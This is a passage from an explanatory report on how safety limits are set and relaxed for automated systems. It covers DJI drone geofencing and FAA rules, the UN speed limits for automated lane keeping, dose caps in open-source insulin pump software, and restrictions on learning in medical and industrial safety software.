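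The old geofencing system was still in force in the United States the week of the collision, so its removal cannot have caused the accident, although Engadget presents it as an example of what happens without geofencing. If anything, the accident is evidence against geofencing as well as Remote ID, because DJI had promised since 2015 to keep its drones away from forest fires. Perhaps the restriction had not reached the drone, or the pilot had unlocked the area. The accident also shows how much damage a very small drone can do to an emergency operation, which is a reason to want an effective limit.

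### What incident data could show

DJI wrote that Europe had seen "no evidence of increased risk" since the 2024 change, while Schulman said there was substantial evidence for the other side. Neither gave figures. Both could be right, because geofencing may have prevented many incursions in 2015, when pilots had few other sources of information, and fewer by 2024.

Counting drone sightings before and after the change would not be enough to show its effect, because the number of drones keeps rising. In 2025 the FAA expected the American commercial fleet alone to pass one million by the end of the year. Someone who sees a drone from a cockpit also often can't tell who made it or whether its pilot had permission. Collisions are better evidence because they leave damage, but they are so rare that a real increase could go unnoticed for years.

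Gates reproduces figures from the detection company Dedrone in which DJI made 83% of the drones detected in Europe, the Middle East and Asia in 2025. The missing geofence may not explain this share. With 70% of the market, DJI would account for most detections anyway, and a detected drone has not necessarily broken a rule.

Europe's staggered rollout allows a better comparison, because Germany and France lost the geofence a year before the last group of countries. Researchers could compare incursions by DJI drones in the two groups during 2024, adjusting for the number of flights. They would still have to separate the effect of losing the geofence from that of new European rules that came into force in the same month.

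### What the law limits instead

The European Union's product rules sort small drones into classes by weight and, for several classes, require manufacturers to build in limits on speed or height. The rules require much less of manufacturers on location. Since January 2024, manufacturers have had to let users download and display the official zones, and the operator is responsible for having the latest version, as DJI explains. This division makes some sense because a height limit can be the same everywhere, while a map of forbidden places changes constantly and needs exceptions.

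In the United States, the most important limit on commercial drones is that they must stay within the pilot's sight. To fly one out of sight, an operator needs a waiver or exemption from the FAA and must show how the drone will detect and avoid other aircraft. Many drones could fly much farther than their pilots can see, so the FAA's rule restricts where they go.

The cap exists because the pilot is expected to watch for other aircraft. To have it lifted, the operator needs another way to detect them. According to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, most approved waivers have relied on ADS-B, a system through which aircraft broadcast their GPS position. Cameras, microphones and ground radar can detect aircraft that don't broadcast, but the drone companies and other parties that GAO interviewed considered them less effective, and combining them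 with ADS-B can add weight.

In August 2025 the FAA proposed a general rule, Part 108, that would make drone flights beyond the operator's sight routine. Drones would have to detect and avoid other aircraft, but a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would sometimes have to give way to a drone, except around airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened public comment on these provisions in January 2026, and GAO found a month later that the agency still lacked specific plans for two-way communication between drones and other aircraft.

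Congress set a deadline of 7 December 2026 for the final rule. On 3 December, the rule was still under review at the White House office that vets regulations, where it had been since July (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The cap on ordinary flights remains for now.

The FAA has also proposed letting operators of critical sites obtain a legal no-fly zone within their own property lines, from the ground up to 400 feet (about 120 m). sUAS News' *No-Fly Zones for Drones* (2026) fairly calls this a "virtual no trespassing sign", since the restriction wouldn't physically stop a drone. During the 2026 football World Cup, police seized drones and arrested pilots who flew too close to events. *Drone seizures and arrests for flying too close to World Cup events* (Skores, 2026) describes a 26-year-old Texan, apparently the kind of pilot DJI had designed its geofence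 for, who faced charges after trying to film a church in Houston.

Other recent American restrictions have a different purpose. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission barred new foreign-made drones from sale because of fears about espionage, and in August 2026 it proposed extending the ban to some DJI models it had already approved, including those with thermal cameras (Popa, 2026, *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved*). Owners could keep flying the drones they had, so the 2025 ban did not restore the limit on where those drones can go.

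### Automated cars and the 60 km/h limit

Regulators restricted automated cars to narrow operating conditions from the start. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate a car within its lane. These are Level 3 systems on the industry's scale of automation, which means the car drives itself in certain conditions and the driver may look away but must take over when the system signals. In a Level 2 system, the driver must keep watching the road and is therefore a human on the loop.

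The regulation dates from June 2020, took effect on 22 January 2021 and has 57 listed parties (United Nations, 2020). Drivers could activate the system only on roads that banned pedestrians and cyclists and had a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The maximum speed was 60 km/h, which in practice limited its use on motorways to traffic jams.

Limiting where the car could drive removed the situations that are hardest for it to interpret, such as a child stepping off a pavement. Limiting its speed reduced how far ahead it had to see, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs about 28 m to stop from 60 km/h and about 130 m from 130 km/h, excluding reaction time. At the higher speed, the car must therefore recognise a stationary obstacle from nearly five times as far away.

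### The increase to 130 km/h

In September 2020, four months before the original regulation took effect, Germany proposed raising the limit to 130 km/h. Experts from eleven other delegations, including China, France, South Korea and the European Commission, broadly supported the proposal, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules. The discussions covered how far away the sensors would have to detect objects and how the car should slow down if its braking or sensing deteriorated.

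The UN forum adopted the speed limit increase in June 2022, and it took effect on 4 January 2023. The amendment also allowed automated lane changes. It added provisions on emergency vehicles, data collection and the manoeuvre that brings a car to a safe state when the driver does not respond, as GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021) records. Use of the system remained restricted to divided roads without pedestrians or cyclists, according to Future Transport-News' *UN regulation increases automated driving speed limit to 130km/h*.

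The Robot Report says that the amendment built on the experience countries had gained since June 2020, but little of that experience can have come from actual driving. Mercedes-Benz, one of the first carmakers with an approved Level 3 system, received its approval only in December 2021, as Carscoops notes, and introduced the system in 2022. The forum voted about six months after that approval. The case for 130 km/h must therefore have rested largely on engineering analysis and the new requirements, and the original 60 km/h limit looks more like a cautious first step than a measured boundary between safe and unsafe speeds.

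FEMA, the European motorcyclists' federation, argued in *United Nations will allow automated cars to manoeuvre at higher speeds* (2022) that motorcycle safety had to come first when automated cars changed lanes at high speed. The higher limit depends on how far away the car can detect other vehicles, and motorcycles are harder to detect in time because they are narrow and can approach quickly from behind.

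### What carmakers did with the permission

Neither of the two German carmakers that sold Level 3 systems let them drive at the legal limit of 130 km/h. Mercedes raised the top speed of its Drive Pilot to 95 km/h in Germany. BMW restricted its Personal Pilot L3 to 60 km/h when it introduced the system in March 2024, more than a year after the legal limit had risen to 130 km/h. BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* (2023) advertised that drivers could do other things at speeds up to 60 km/h.

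Outsiders cannot easily tell whether BMW deliberately capped the system's capability or whether its technical limit happened to match the old legal limit.

BMW charged €6,000 for its Level 3 system, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*, and cited limited benefit and weak demand when it decided to drop the system from the revised 7 Series, due in April 2026. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) attributes the problem to expensive technology that drivers could use in only a few situations. S&P Global (2026) adds that the systems regularly deactivated themselves. BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that demand was not yet high enough to make Level 3 profitable. Stellantis, which owns Peugeot and Fiat, had shelved its own Level 3 programme in 2025.

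Mercedes also left Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class. It told WardsAuto that it was working on a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h), the maximum the UN rule permits.

In the meantime, both companies have turned to advanced Level 2 systems. BMW's replacement lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h as long as they keep their eyes on the road, according to EVMagz. That is more than twice the Level 3 version's top speed, but the driver must supervise the car constantly. BMW has in effect replaced a tight speed limit with a tight limit on autonomy, and buyers seem to prefer this. Whether it is safer depends on how well drivers keep paying attention when they rarely have to intervene.

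In June 2026 the same UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, which set common safety requirements and a shared validation method, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. A month earlier, the United Kingdom had proposed further changes to Regulation 157. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), these would delete a leftover reference to 60 km/h from the introduction and require manufacturers to report critical incidents to the authority that approved the car. These reports would provide some of the road evidence that was scarce in 2022.

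### A withdrawn cap and a raised one

DJI and the UN forum each relaxed a limit after about a decade of argument over what drones and cars should be allowed to do. The higher speed limit for cars took effect more than two years after Germany proposed it, which gave other governments time to demand conditions. DJI's change in the United States took effect as the company announced it. DJI did not have to show that warnings would work as well as blocking flights, because nobody had required it to block them.

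The legal process involved commercial interests. Germany, home to BMW and Mercedes, asked for the higher limit before any car had used the lower one under the regulation. But carmakers must still show an approval authority that their systems meet the added requirements before using the higher limit, whereas drone owners only had to install an update to fly past DJI's old boundaries.

The voluntary cap's one clear advantage was speed, since a company can act before legislators have agreed on a definition. DJI had no-fly zones in 2013 and blocked its drones from flying in Washington within days of the White House crash, while Schumer's bill did not pass. When DJI withdrew its cap, it argued that the law had caught up. It was partly right, because there were now official maps, Remote ID and penalties. But the law did not require drones to refuse to enter restricted areas, so without the cap,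 enforcing the boundary was left to the pilot and the police.

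## Dose limits on automated insulin pumps

Designers limit how much insulin an automated pump can deliver. They cannot make the pump safer by restricting where it operates, because people wear it everywhere, including in bed.

People with type 1 diabetes produce almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it for life. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages the body over the years and can make a person dangerously ill within days. Too much can lower glucose so far that the person has a seizure, passes out or dies.

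*A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* (Blauw, Keith-Hynes and colleagues, 2016) describes the three main parts of an automated system. A sensor under the skin estimates glucose, an algorithm calculates a dose, and a pump infuses the insulin.

Automating insulin doses is hard because insulin acts slowly. The open-source dosing app iAPS assumes that ordinary rapid-acting insulin peaks 75 minutes after delivery and works for five hours, according to its guide *OpenAPS Main Settings*. A pump can stop delivering insulin but cannot remove it from the body, so an excessive dose at 2 a.m. may do most of its damage after 3 a.m.

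The sensor can also be wrong. In the comparisons that Blauw and colleagues cite, sensors were off by 11% to 20% on average and were less accurate when glucose was low. Sensors have improved since then, but a reading that is far too high can still make the algorithm deliver insulin that the person doesn't need.

Three terms describe what the pump does:

- The basal rate is the slow background flow of insulin that a person needs even without eating, measured in units per hour (U/h).
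- A bolus is a dose that the pump delivers all at once, usually to cover a meal or bring down high glucose.
- Insulin on board is insulin that the pump has delivered but that has not yet acted.

### A limit designed around the worst malfunction

OpenAPS is an open-source project that lets people build their own automated insulin delivery systems from approved pumps and sensors and ordinary computer hardware. Thousands of people have used it. According to its reference design, its first algorithm, oref0, is meant to stay safe even if a bug makes it send the same command repeatedly.

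Insulin pumps limit the size of each bolus but generally not how often boluses can be given. If a pump's limit were 5 units per bolus, a faulty program could order 5 units every five minutes and deliver 60 units in an hour, which could kill the patient, without exceeding the limit. Flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX had a similar gap, since it could keep repeating an action of limited size.

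oref0 therefore changes only the basal rate, typically for 30 minutes at a time. If the software repeats the command, the pump keeps infusing at the same rate for slightly longer. If the software loses contact with the pump, the temporary rate runs out and the pump returns to its normal schedule.

Under a second constraint, oref0 must keep the temporary rate low enough that the person can easily counteract the insulin with fast-acting carbohydrate, such as glucose tablets or juice. People with type 1 diabetes already have to eat extra carbohydrate every day or two for other reasons, so they would know how to treat low blood sugar caused by a malfunction. Unlike the force limits on robots, which are based on what a body can tolerate, this limit is based on what a person can correct afterwards.

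In practice, the highest rate oref0 can set is the lowest of three numbers:

- the maximum temporary rate set on the pump
- three times the highest basal rate in the person's daily schedule
- four times the basal rate scheduled at that moment

If a person's pump has a maximum of 3.0 U/h, their highest scheduled rate is 1.2 U/h and their current scheduled rate is 0.6 U/h, the cap is 2.4 U/h. This is the lowest of the pump's maximum (3.0 U/h), three times the highest scheduled rate (3.6 U/h) and four times the current scheduled rate (2.4 U/h). At the cap, the person receives 1.8 U/h more than scheduled.

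If the algorithm wrongly orders the maximum once and then loses contact, the excess after 30 minutes is 0.9 U. A person who needs 10 g of carbohydrate to offset each unit would need 9 g, or two or three glucose tablets.

The cap has a cost when the person really does need more insulin. oref0 predicts where glucose will settle with a simple formula:

eventual glucose = current glucose − (sensitivity × insulin on board)

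Sensitivity is how much one unit of insulin lowers glucose. If the same person has a glucose level of 260 mg/dL, a sensitivity of 40 mg/dL per unit and 1.5 U on board, glucose should settle at 200 mg/dL. Lowering it to 100 mg/dL would take another 2.5 U. To deliver that in half an hour, the pump would have to run at 5.6 U/h, but the cap allows only 2.4 U/h, so delivering the extra insulin takes about 83 minutes. The cap also prevents oref0 from replacing a mealtime bolus, so users still have to give their own.

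The two multiples are limits in the OpenAPS software, so a serious enough bug could disable them. The pump is a separate device with its own maximum rate, and it ignores any command above that rate. If both multiples failed in this example, the pump would still limit the rate to 3.0 U/h, and the excess after 30 minutes would be 1.2 U instead of 0.9 U.

### Why the total needs a limit too

A rate limit does not stop a small error from adding up. If a faulty sensor reports high glucose for three hours and the algorithm keeps renewing the 2.4 U/h rate, the excess insulin reaches 5.4 U. The person then needs 54 g of carbohydrate (about half a litre of fruit juice) to offset it, but may be asleep.

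If that insulin's effect faded evenly over five hours, about 3.8 U would still be active at the end. But the other 1.6 U would already have lowered the person's glucose, so the total amount of carbohydrate needed would be the same.

OpenAPS therefore added a second setting, maximum insulin on board. In oref0, it limits how much active insulin the algorithm can add on top of the user's own boluses. With a limit of 2 U, the algorithm in this example would have to stop adding insulin after about 67 minutes, or slightly later allowing for the insulin that had already acted. Offsetting the added insulin that was still active would take at most 20 g of carbohydrate.

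The default limit is zero. At that setting, the algorithm can cut insulin when it predicts low glucose, and can later replace some of what it withheld, but it cannot add insulin just because glucose is high. OpenAPS's *Going beyond low glucose suspend mode* suggests that users might raise the limit after several days or weeks, when they feel comfortable. Running the setup program again resets the limit to zero.

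To enforce a limit on the total dose, the software needs a record of every recent dose, including any the user gave by hand. It can enforce a maximum rate without that record. But a dangerous amount of insulin could build up slowly under the rate limit alone, and if the records were wrong, a system with only the total limit could deliver too much.

AndroidAPS, a phone app that uses the OpenAPS algorithms, adds limits that users cannot change in its settings. AndroidAPS's *Key AAPS features* lists a maximum temporary rate of 2 U/h for a child and 10 U/h for an adult. In the newer algorithm, it lists a maximum insulin on board of 7 U for a child and 22 U for an adult. These are outer limits, and most people rely mainly on lower limits they set for themselves. At 10 g per unit, offsetting 22 U would take 220 g of carbohydrate, though much of that insulin may cover food the person has already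 eaten.

### Small boluses and the checks that came with them

OpenAPS's ban on boluses made the system slow to respond after meals. Its later algorithm, oref1, allows small boluses if they pass several checks, and can deliver one every five minutes. The project calls these doses supermicroboluses.

1. The software checks how much insulin is left in the pump's reservoir and reads the full history of doses.
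2. It calculates the dose and the reservoir level it should find when the pump is about to deliver it.
3. It works out how long the basal rate would have to stay at zero for glucose to return to a safe range if the body absorbed no more carbohydrate. It sets that zero rate, if needed, and confirms that the pump is running it.
4. Immediately before dosing, it checks the reservoir again and makes sure no other bolus is under way.

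The pump stops basal insulin before it delivers the small bolus, so if the computer then loses contact, the pump will keep withholding basal insulin for long enough to offset the bolus. The second reservoir check detects insulin that the software had not recorded, for example because the user gave a bolus or a second computer was controlling the same pump.

The reference design also limits each small bolus to a third of the insulin the person needs, so two computers that dosed at the same moment would deliver at most two thirds. OpenAPS's user guide *oref1 (super advanced features)* instead gives the limit as the smallest of half the insulin needed, 30 minutes' worth of basal insulin, and whatever remains under the maximum insulin on board. With a limit of one half, two computers could together deliver the full amount, which leaves no margin if the estimate of the insulin needed is too high.

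Even with small doses, oref1 can deliver insulin faster than oref0 could. For the person with a basal rate of 0.6 U/h, 30 minutes of basal insulin is 0.3 U, so twelve doses of that size in an hour would total 3.6 U, compared with the old cap of 2.4 U/h. A sensor that kept reporting a false rise could bring the person to a limit of 2 U on board in about 40 minutes instead of 67. The limit on total insulin on board matters more in oref1 because its rate limit is looser.

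OpenAPS tells users to run the older algorithm for more than two weeks first and to check their settings with a tool that analyses past data. AndroidAPS does not offer round-the-clock small boluses with the FreeStyle Libre 1, an older sensor that could repeat old data indefinitely if it failed.

Other designers chose different limits for the same problem. Loop, another open-source system, can either change only the basal rate or automatically deliver 40% of the recommended bolus, according to LoopKit's *Bolus Recommendations*. Tandem's commercial Control-IQ system delivers automatic correction boluses no more than once an hour, as *Use of Automated Insulin Delivery in Pregnancies Complicated by Type 1 Diabetes* notes. The pumps had no such limit on bolus frequency when OpenAPS banned boluses.

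### The commercial sequence

Manufacturers also began with systems that could only withhold insulin. Blauw and colleagues report that a pump that suspended delivery when glucose was low gained approval in Europe in 2009 and in the United States in 2013. As of mid-2016, no regulator had approved a system that could also increase insulin when glucose was high.

Partial automation came next, with systems such as Control-IQ, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared in December 2019. These systems are called "hybrid" because the algorithm adjusts insulin between meals but the user still enters information about food. Entering a meal lets the insulin start working earlier. Otherwise, the algorithm can respond only after glucose has begun to rise, and the insulin will not peak for another hour or so.

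In October 2026, Isaacs (2026) wrote in *Diabetes Dialogue* that automated systems still usually relied on users to announce meals and exercise. She was describing new criteria from the charity Breakthrough T1D for "fully closed-loop" systems, which must work without requiring these announcements. Glucose must be below 54 mg/dL less than 1% of the time. Systems in the lowest class must also keep it between 70 and 140 mg/dL more than half the time, which is roughly equal to 70% of the time in the usual range of 70 to 180. Those in the highest class must keep it between 70 and 140 more than 90% of the time.

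MiniMed's new Vivera algorithm comes close to the lowest class, judging by the small trial that Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, describes. The trial put 24 adults with type 1 diabetes through three consecutive three-week phases:

| Meal announcements | Time at 70–180 mg/dL |
|---|---|
| Every meal | 82.3% |
| None | 73.8% |
| When the user chose | 76.7% |

When these participants didn't announce meals, they spent about two hours less per day in the target glucose range. Dangerous lows did not noticeably increase, as their glucose was below 54 mg/dL only 0.2% to 0.3% of the time with or without announcements. But the participants already managed their diabetes unusually well, spending about 83% of their time in range on MiniMed's previous system. The result may not hold for people who often forget to announce meals, who have the most to gain from full automation.

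Researchers have tested CamAPS HX, a system that requires no meal announcements, in both type 1 and type 2 diabetes. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* (2026) describes a crossover trial in 26 adults on dialysis. They spent 52.8% of their time in the target glucose range with the system, compared with 37.7% with conventional treatment. They also spent slightly less time with low glucose when using the system. One person had a severe low during the automated period, while the algorithm was not running. People with type 2 diabetes usually still make some insulin and respond less strongly to it, so this result is weak evidence about the risk in type 1.

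*Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents* comes from a trial of the same system in 24 teenagers with type 1 diabetes and poor glucose control. The participants did not have to count carbohydrate or announce meals. They could use the "Boost" and "Ease Off" functions to make the algorithm more or less aggressive, but the researchers told them not to use these routinely.

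Some of the newest systems use neural networks, and Isaacs reports that these have reached phase 3 trials. It is still unclear how fast they adapt when someone's activity changes from day to day. Any that kept learning after release would also be subject to the rules on algorithms that change after approval.

### What the trials found

In 2019 the FDA warned people against using unapproved devices or algorithms to deliver insulin. The CREATE trial was meant to address such safety concerns, according to The Hospitalist. It was the first randomised controlled trial to compare an open-source automated system with a pump and sensor that did not communicate. Most participants had never used an automated system.

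The trial, published in 2022, randomly assigned 44 people to a version of AndroidAPS with a standard OpenAPS algorithm and 53 to the separate pump and sensor. About half were children aged 7 to 15, and the rest were 16 to 70. The main measure was the share of time that glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL during the last two of the 24 weeks.

The share of time that blood sugar stayed in the target range rose from 61.2% to 71.2% in the automated group and fell from 57.7% to 54.5% in the other group. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.2 to 18.8), or 3 hours 21 minutes more in range each day for the automated group. Nobody in either group had severely low blood sugar or ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. Two people in the automated group withdrew because of connection problems.

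This is strong evidence that the system controls glucose better than a person with an unconnected pump. The safety evidence is weaker because severe events are rare, and 44 people over 24 weeks provide only about 20 person-years of use. Even with no severe lows in that time, the true rate could be as high as about 15 per 100 people per year.

Other studies support the same conclusion. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) followed 558 people who started using Loop. Their average time in range rose from 67% to 73% over six months, but the study had no comparison group. *Analysis of “Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System”* (Wilkinson and de Bock, 2023) discusses a crossover trial of AndroidAPS in 20 people that raised no safety concerns in four weeks. *Open-source automated insulin delivery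 shows comparable glycemic outcomes* (Hejla, Hawke and colleagues, 2026) found similar glucose control in young Canadians using open-source systems and those using a commercial one, but families chose their own systems, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

Evidence for automated insulin delivery in type 2 diabetes has grown quickly. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) combined ten randomised trials with 786 participants and found that automation increased the time blood sugar stayed in the normal range by about 22 percentage points, or more than five hours a day. In October 2026 the FDA cleared another system, twiist, for adults with type 2 diabetes who use insulin. Bellini reports that in twiist's 13-week trial of 307 adults, time in range rose from 57% to 73% and nobody had severe low blood sugar.

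None of these trials compared the same algorithm with tighter and looser dose limits, so none isolates the effect of the limits. *Full closed loop open‐source algorithm performance comparison in pigs with diabetes* (2021) comes somewhat closer to testing how the choice of algorithm affects safety. It compared AndroidAPS and Loop in diabetic pigs, without meal announcements. The pigs spent 58% of their time in range on AndroidAPS, which used small boluses, and 35% on Loop. Around lunch, their glucose was low 1.4% of the time on AndroidAPS and 10% on Loop. Letting an algorithm give boluses therefore need not cause more lows, although the two systems differed in many other ways.

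### Loosening the limit one user at a time

AndroidAPS's *Compléter les objectifs* describes eleven objectives that unlock the app's features in order. Early on, users must pass a multiple-choice exam in which a wrong answer locks the question for an hour.

For at least seven days, the app then suggests changes to the basal rate, and users must accept at least 20 of them by hand. After another stage, in which they learn how the app calculates its suggestions, users let it act alone, but only to withhold insulin. For at least five days, the app holds the maximum insulin on board at zero, whatever the user has set. Users can then raise that limit gradually. Small boluses become available only at the ninth objective, which takes at least 28 days.

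The stage that only withholds insulin gives users a fairly safe way to find mistakes in their settings. If someone's basal rate is too high, glucose keeps falling and the app keeps suspending delivery. The user can see the problem and correct the rate before the algorithm is allowed to add insulin.

But the app mostly measures time and knowledge, not safety. Although AndroidAPS advises users to look for frequent lows during the five days, the documented requirement is only to wait, with no limit on the number of lows. Five days can reveal a badly chosen basal rate but are unlikely to reveal a rare sensor fault or a software bug that appears once a year.

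For those rarer problems, the gradual approach depends on the experience of earlier users. OpenAPS says its community accumulated millions of hours of use while improving the algorithm, and that oref1 proved at least as safe as its predecessor in real-world testing, but it gives no event rates to support the safety claim. The trials also don't show that each person needs to pass through every stage. The teenagers who tried CamAPS HX went straight from pumps without automation to a fully automated system, though researchers supervised them.

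Users and doctors also have a medical reason to loosen the limits, because too little insulin harms the wearer. Blauw and colleagues list underdosing alongside overdosing as a main hazard. The tightest limit is not necessarily the safest for people who rarely give themselves a bolus. Bellini reports that clinicians familiar with twiist found that a higher maximum basal rate let the system correct high glucose quickly, even in these people.

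Pressure to relax a limit can raise it beyond what its safety rationale supports. AndroidAPS initially limits a small bolus to 30 minutes' worth of basal insulin. Users can raise this limit, but the recommended maximum is 90 minutes' worth, because stopping the basal flow might not offset a larger dose if glucose began to fall. An experimental option can multiply the usual limit by up to five, which would raise a 30-minute limit to 150 minutes. Users can enable this option only in the engineering mode of a development version, and completing the objectives does not unlock it.

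AndroidAPS can also tighten the limit automatically. If it detects duplicate glucose readings, a sign that the sensor data may be wrong, it switches back to the mode that only withholds insulin.

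## Limits on learning and complexity in safety-critical software

The dose limits on an insulin pump work however good its algorithm is, but other limits apply to the algorithm itself. Makers of medical devices, aircraft and industrial safety systems usually stop their software from learning once it is in use, and they often keep its most critical part simple enough for a person to check. Both practices limit the software's intelligence, because it might perform better if it could adapt or use more elaborate methods. Makers accept this possible loss because someone has to show before release how the software will behave in use.

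### Why continued learning undermines a test

A test of a machine-learning model measures its behavior with one particular set of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If software handles 3,000 randomly chosen cases without a mistake, its error rate is probably below one in 1,000 (with 95% confidence). But this holds only if the parameters stay the same throughout the test and afterward in use. If the software adjusts them after every case, each version has been tested on only one case, and the version a customer is using may not have been tested at all.

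A small change to a neural network can affect more than the behaviour it was meant to change, because the network spreads what it has learned across shared parameters. In ordinary software, an engineer can often change one module and retest only the parts that depend on it. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), which reproduces an ISO/IEC technical report, warns that training data added to reduce one risk can also affect the measures against other risks. For example, a scan-reading model that learns to spot a rare tumour might get worse at spotting a common one, and nobody would know without repeating the whole test.

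According to the same report, continuous learning can overemphasise common data at the expense of extreme but critical conditions. For example, a fire detector that learned from ten years without a fire would have many examples of normal conditions but none of a fire. Systems that learn by trial and error must also try actions whose results they cannot yet predict, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in a chemical plant.

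### Locked algorithms in medical devices

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA reviews a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged in use. A maker that wants to change a device significantly generally has to apply again. This suits a scanner or a pacemaker, but software that changed itself every week would need a new application every week, so makers submitted locked algorithms. In December 2024, Healthcare Dive described the AI devices then on the American market as locked. The FDA's approval process therefore limited learning without specifically banning it.

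When a device's software is locked, a maker that collects better data must either keep selling the older version or go through another review. In 2019 the FDA proposed a way around this, the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes future changes when it first applies, and the agency authorises them along with the device. Congress later wrote such plans into law for all types of device. According to FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, the agency published draft guidance on AI devices in April 2023 and the final version in December 2024. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the agency reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025.

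A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the changed device must reach.
- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will gather data, retrain the model, test it and release the update.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately and of all the changes together.

According to Baumhardt's *Small Change* (2025), the FDA recommends limiting the number of changes in each plan. Test data should come from several sites and must be independent of the training data. If a change fails its test and the maker cannot resolve the failure, the maker must record this and leave the device unchanged. A maker that departs from its plan without permission risks having its products seized.

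One permitted change was to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the maker retrained the locked model under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. The update had to meet the original targets for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease correctly identified as having it) and specificity (the share of people without the disease correctly identified as not having it). No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The maker also had to confirm that the update was not meaningfully worse than the previous version in any subgroup compared.

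Suppose the targets were 80% sensitivity and 85% specificity. A retrained version that scored 85% and 87% could go to hospitals without another review. One that scored 92% and 82% would need another review, even though it would find more of the people who were ill, because it would also give more healthy people false alarms than the target allows.

If the model turned out to detect lung cancer too, the maker would have to apply to the FDA again before selling it for that purpose. The plan would not cover the new use, however well the model performed. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* lists new intended uses, autonomous learning and unrestricted replacement of the model among the changes a plan generally does not permit. Baumhardt notes that makers should state whether each change will be automatic or manual,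 so some updates can still be automatic, but they must also follow the authorised method and meet its targets.

Another provision stops small changes from accumulating across generations of products. Many devices reach the American market by being shown to be substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change plan, the FDA requires the new device to be compared with the version it cleared, not one later changed under that plan, so a competitor cannot start from a version the agency never reviewed.

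Few makers have used the plans so far. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) covers AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of the 794 devices (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The share may be rising. IntuitionLabs, citing another source, puts it at 10.2% for new clearances in 2025. Neither figure covers devices authorised in 2026.

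Dabek and colleagues call the low use a possible missed opportunity and say that the barriers remain unidentified. Some makers may not intend to retrain their models. The study also found that public records were incomplete, listing the permitted changes for 90% of the plans and describing the protocol for 83%. Where either is missing, an outsider cannot fully check whether an updated device is still within its cap.

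The European Union's AI Act contains a similar exception. A substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, but not if the provider defined the change in advance and documented it in the original assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be. A vague definition could let a provider change nearly anything, so how much this rule limits changes will depend on how strictly assessors interpret it.

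### What IEC 61508 says about AI

Factories, power stations and oil platforms have automatic safety functions, such as shutting a valve when pressure gets too high. IEC 61508, the basic international standard for the electronics and software that carry out these functions, grades the functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4. For a function that acts only in an emergency, the probability of failure when needed must be below one in 10 at SIL 1, one in 100 at SIL 2 and one in 10,000 at SIL 4.

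For each level, the standard rates software design techniques, including "Artificial intelligence - fault correction". The IEC's 1997 draft makes no recommendation for or against this technique at SIL 1 and marks it "NR", positively not recommended, at SIL 2, 3 and 4. The 2010 edition kept these ratings. *AI at work* (2021) confirms the neutral rating at SIL 1, and Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* confirms the NR ratings at the higher levels.

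"Not recommended" is weaker than a ban. Under the draft's definition, designers who use such a technique should explain why during safety planning and agree their reasons with the assessor. The entry covers only AI that corrects faults, which is narrower than its reputation suggests. Another part of the 2010 edition describes AI as a very efficient way to support supervision in some systems.

Engineers have often read the table more strictly. Lundteigen's university course text, *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, states that the standard does not permit AI at all. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) treats learning as a kind of "dynamic reconfiguration", which has its own entry in the table and the same negative ratings above SIL 1. On that reading, the standard discourages safety software that rewrites itself in operation, whatever its purpose.

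The stricter readings go beyond the wording, but the rest of the standard gives them some support. Lundteigen lists properties that it requires and that a trained model has difficulty providing:

- Designers must show that the specification is correct, but a trained model's specification is only implicit in its data.
- They must show that the design is free of faults, but nobody can review a network's parameters as they would review ordinary code.
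- The software must be simple enough to understand and verify fully.
- It must behave predictably every time the plant calls on it.

Analog Devices explains the preference for simplicity with a remark by the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who distinguished software so simple that it obviously has no deficiencies from software so complicated that it has no obvious ones. Testing can show that a complicated program has no obvious deficiencies, but only a simple program can give an assessor the stronger assurance that it obviously has none. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) adds that AI makes the whole system more complex, which can weaken its integrity when engineers modify it later.

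### What the newer documents allow

ISO and IEC published their technical report on AI and functional safety, TR 5469, in 2024. It offers guidance without imposing requirements, and it contains an example of a scheme that ties permission to learn to the AI's role:

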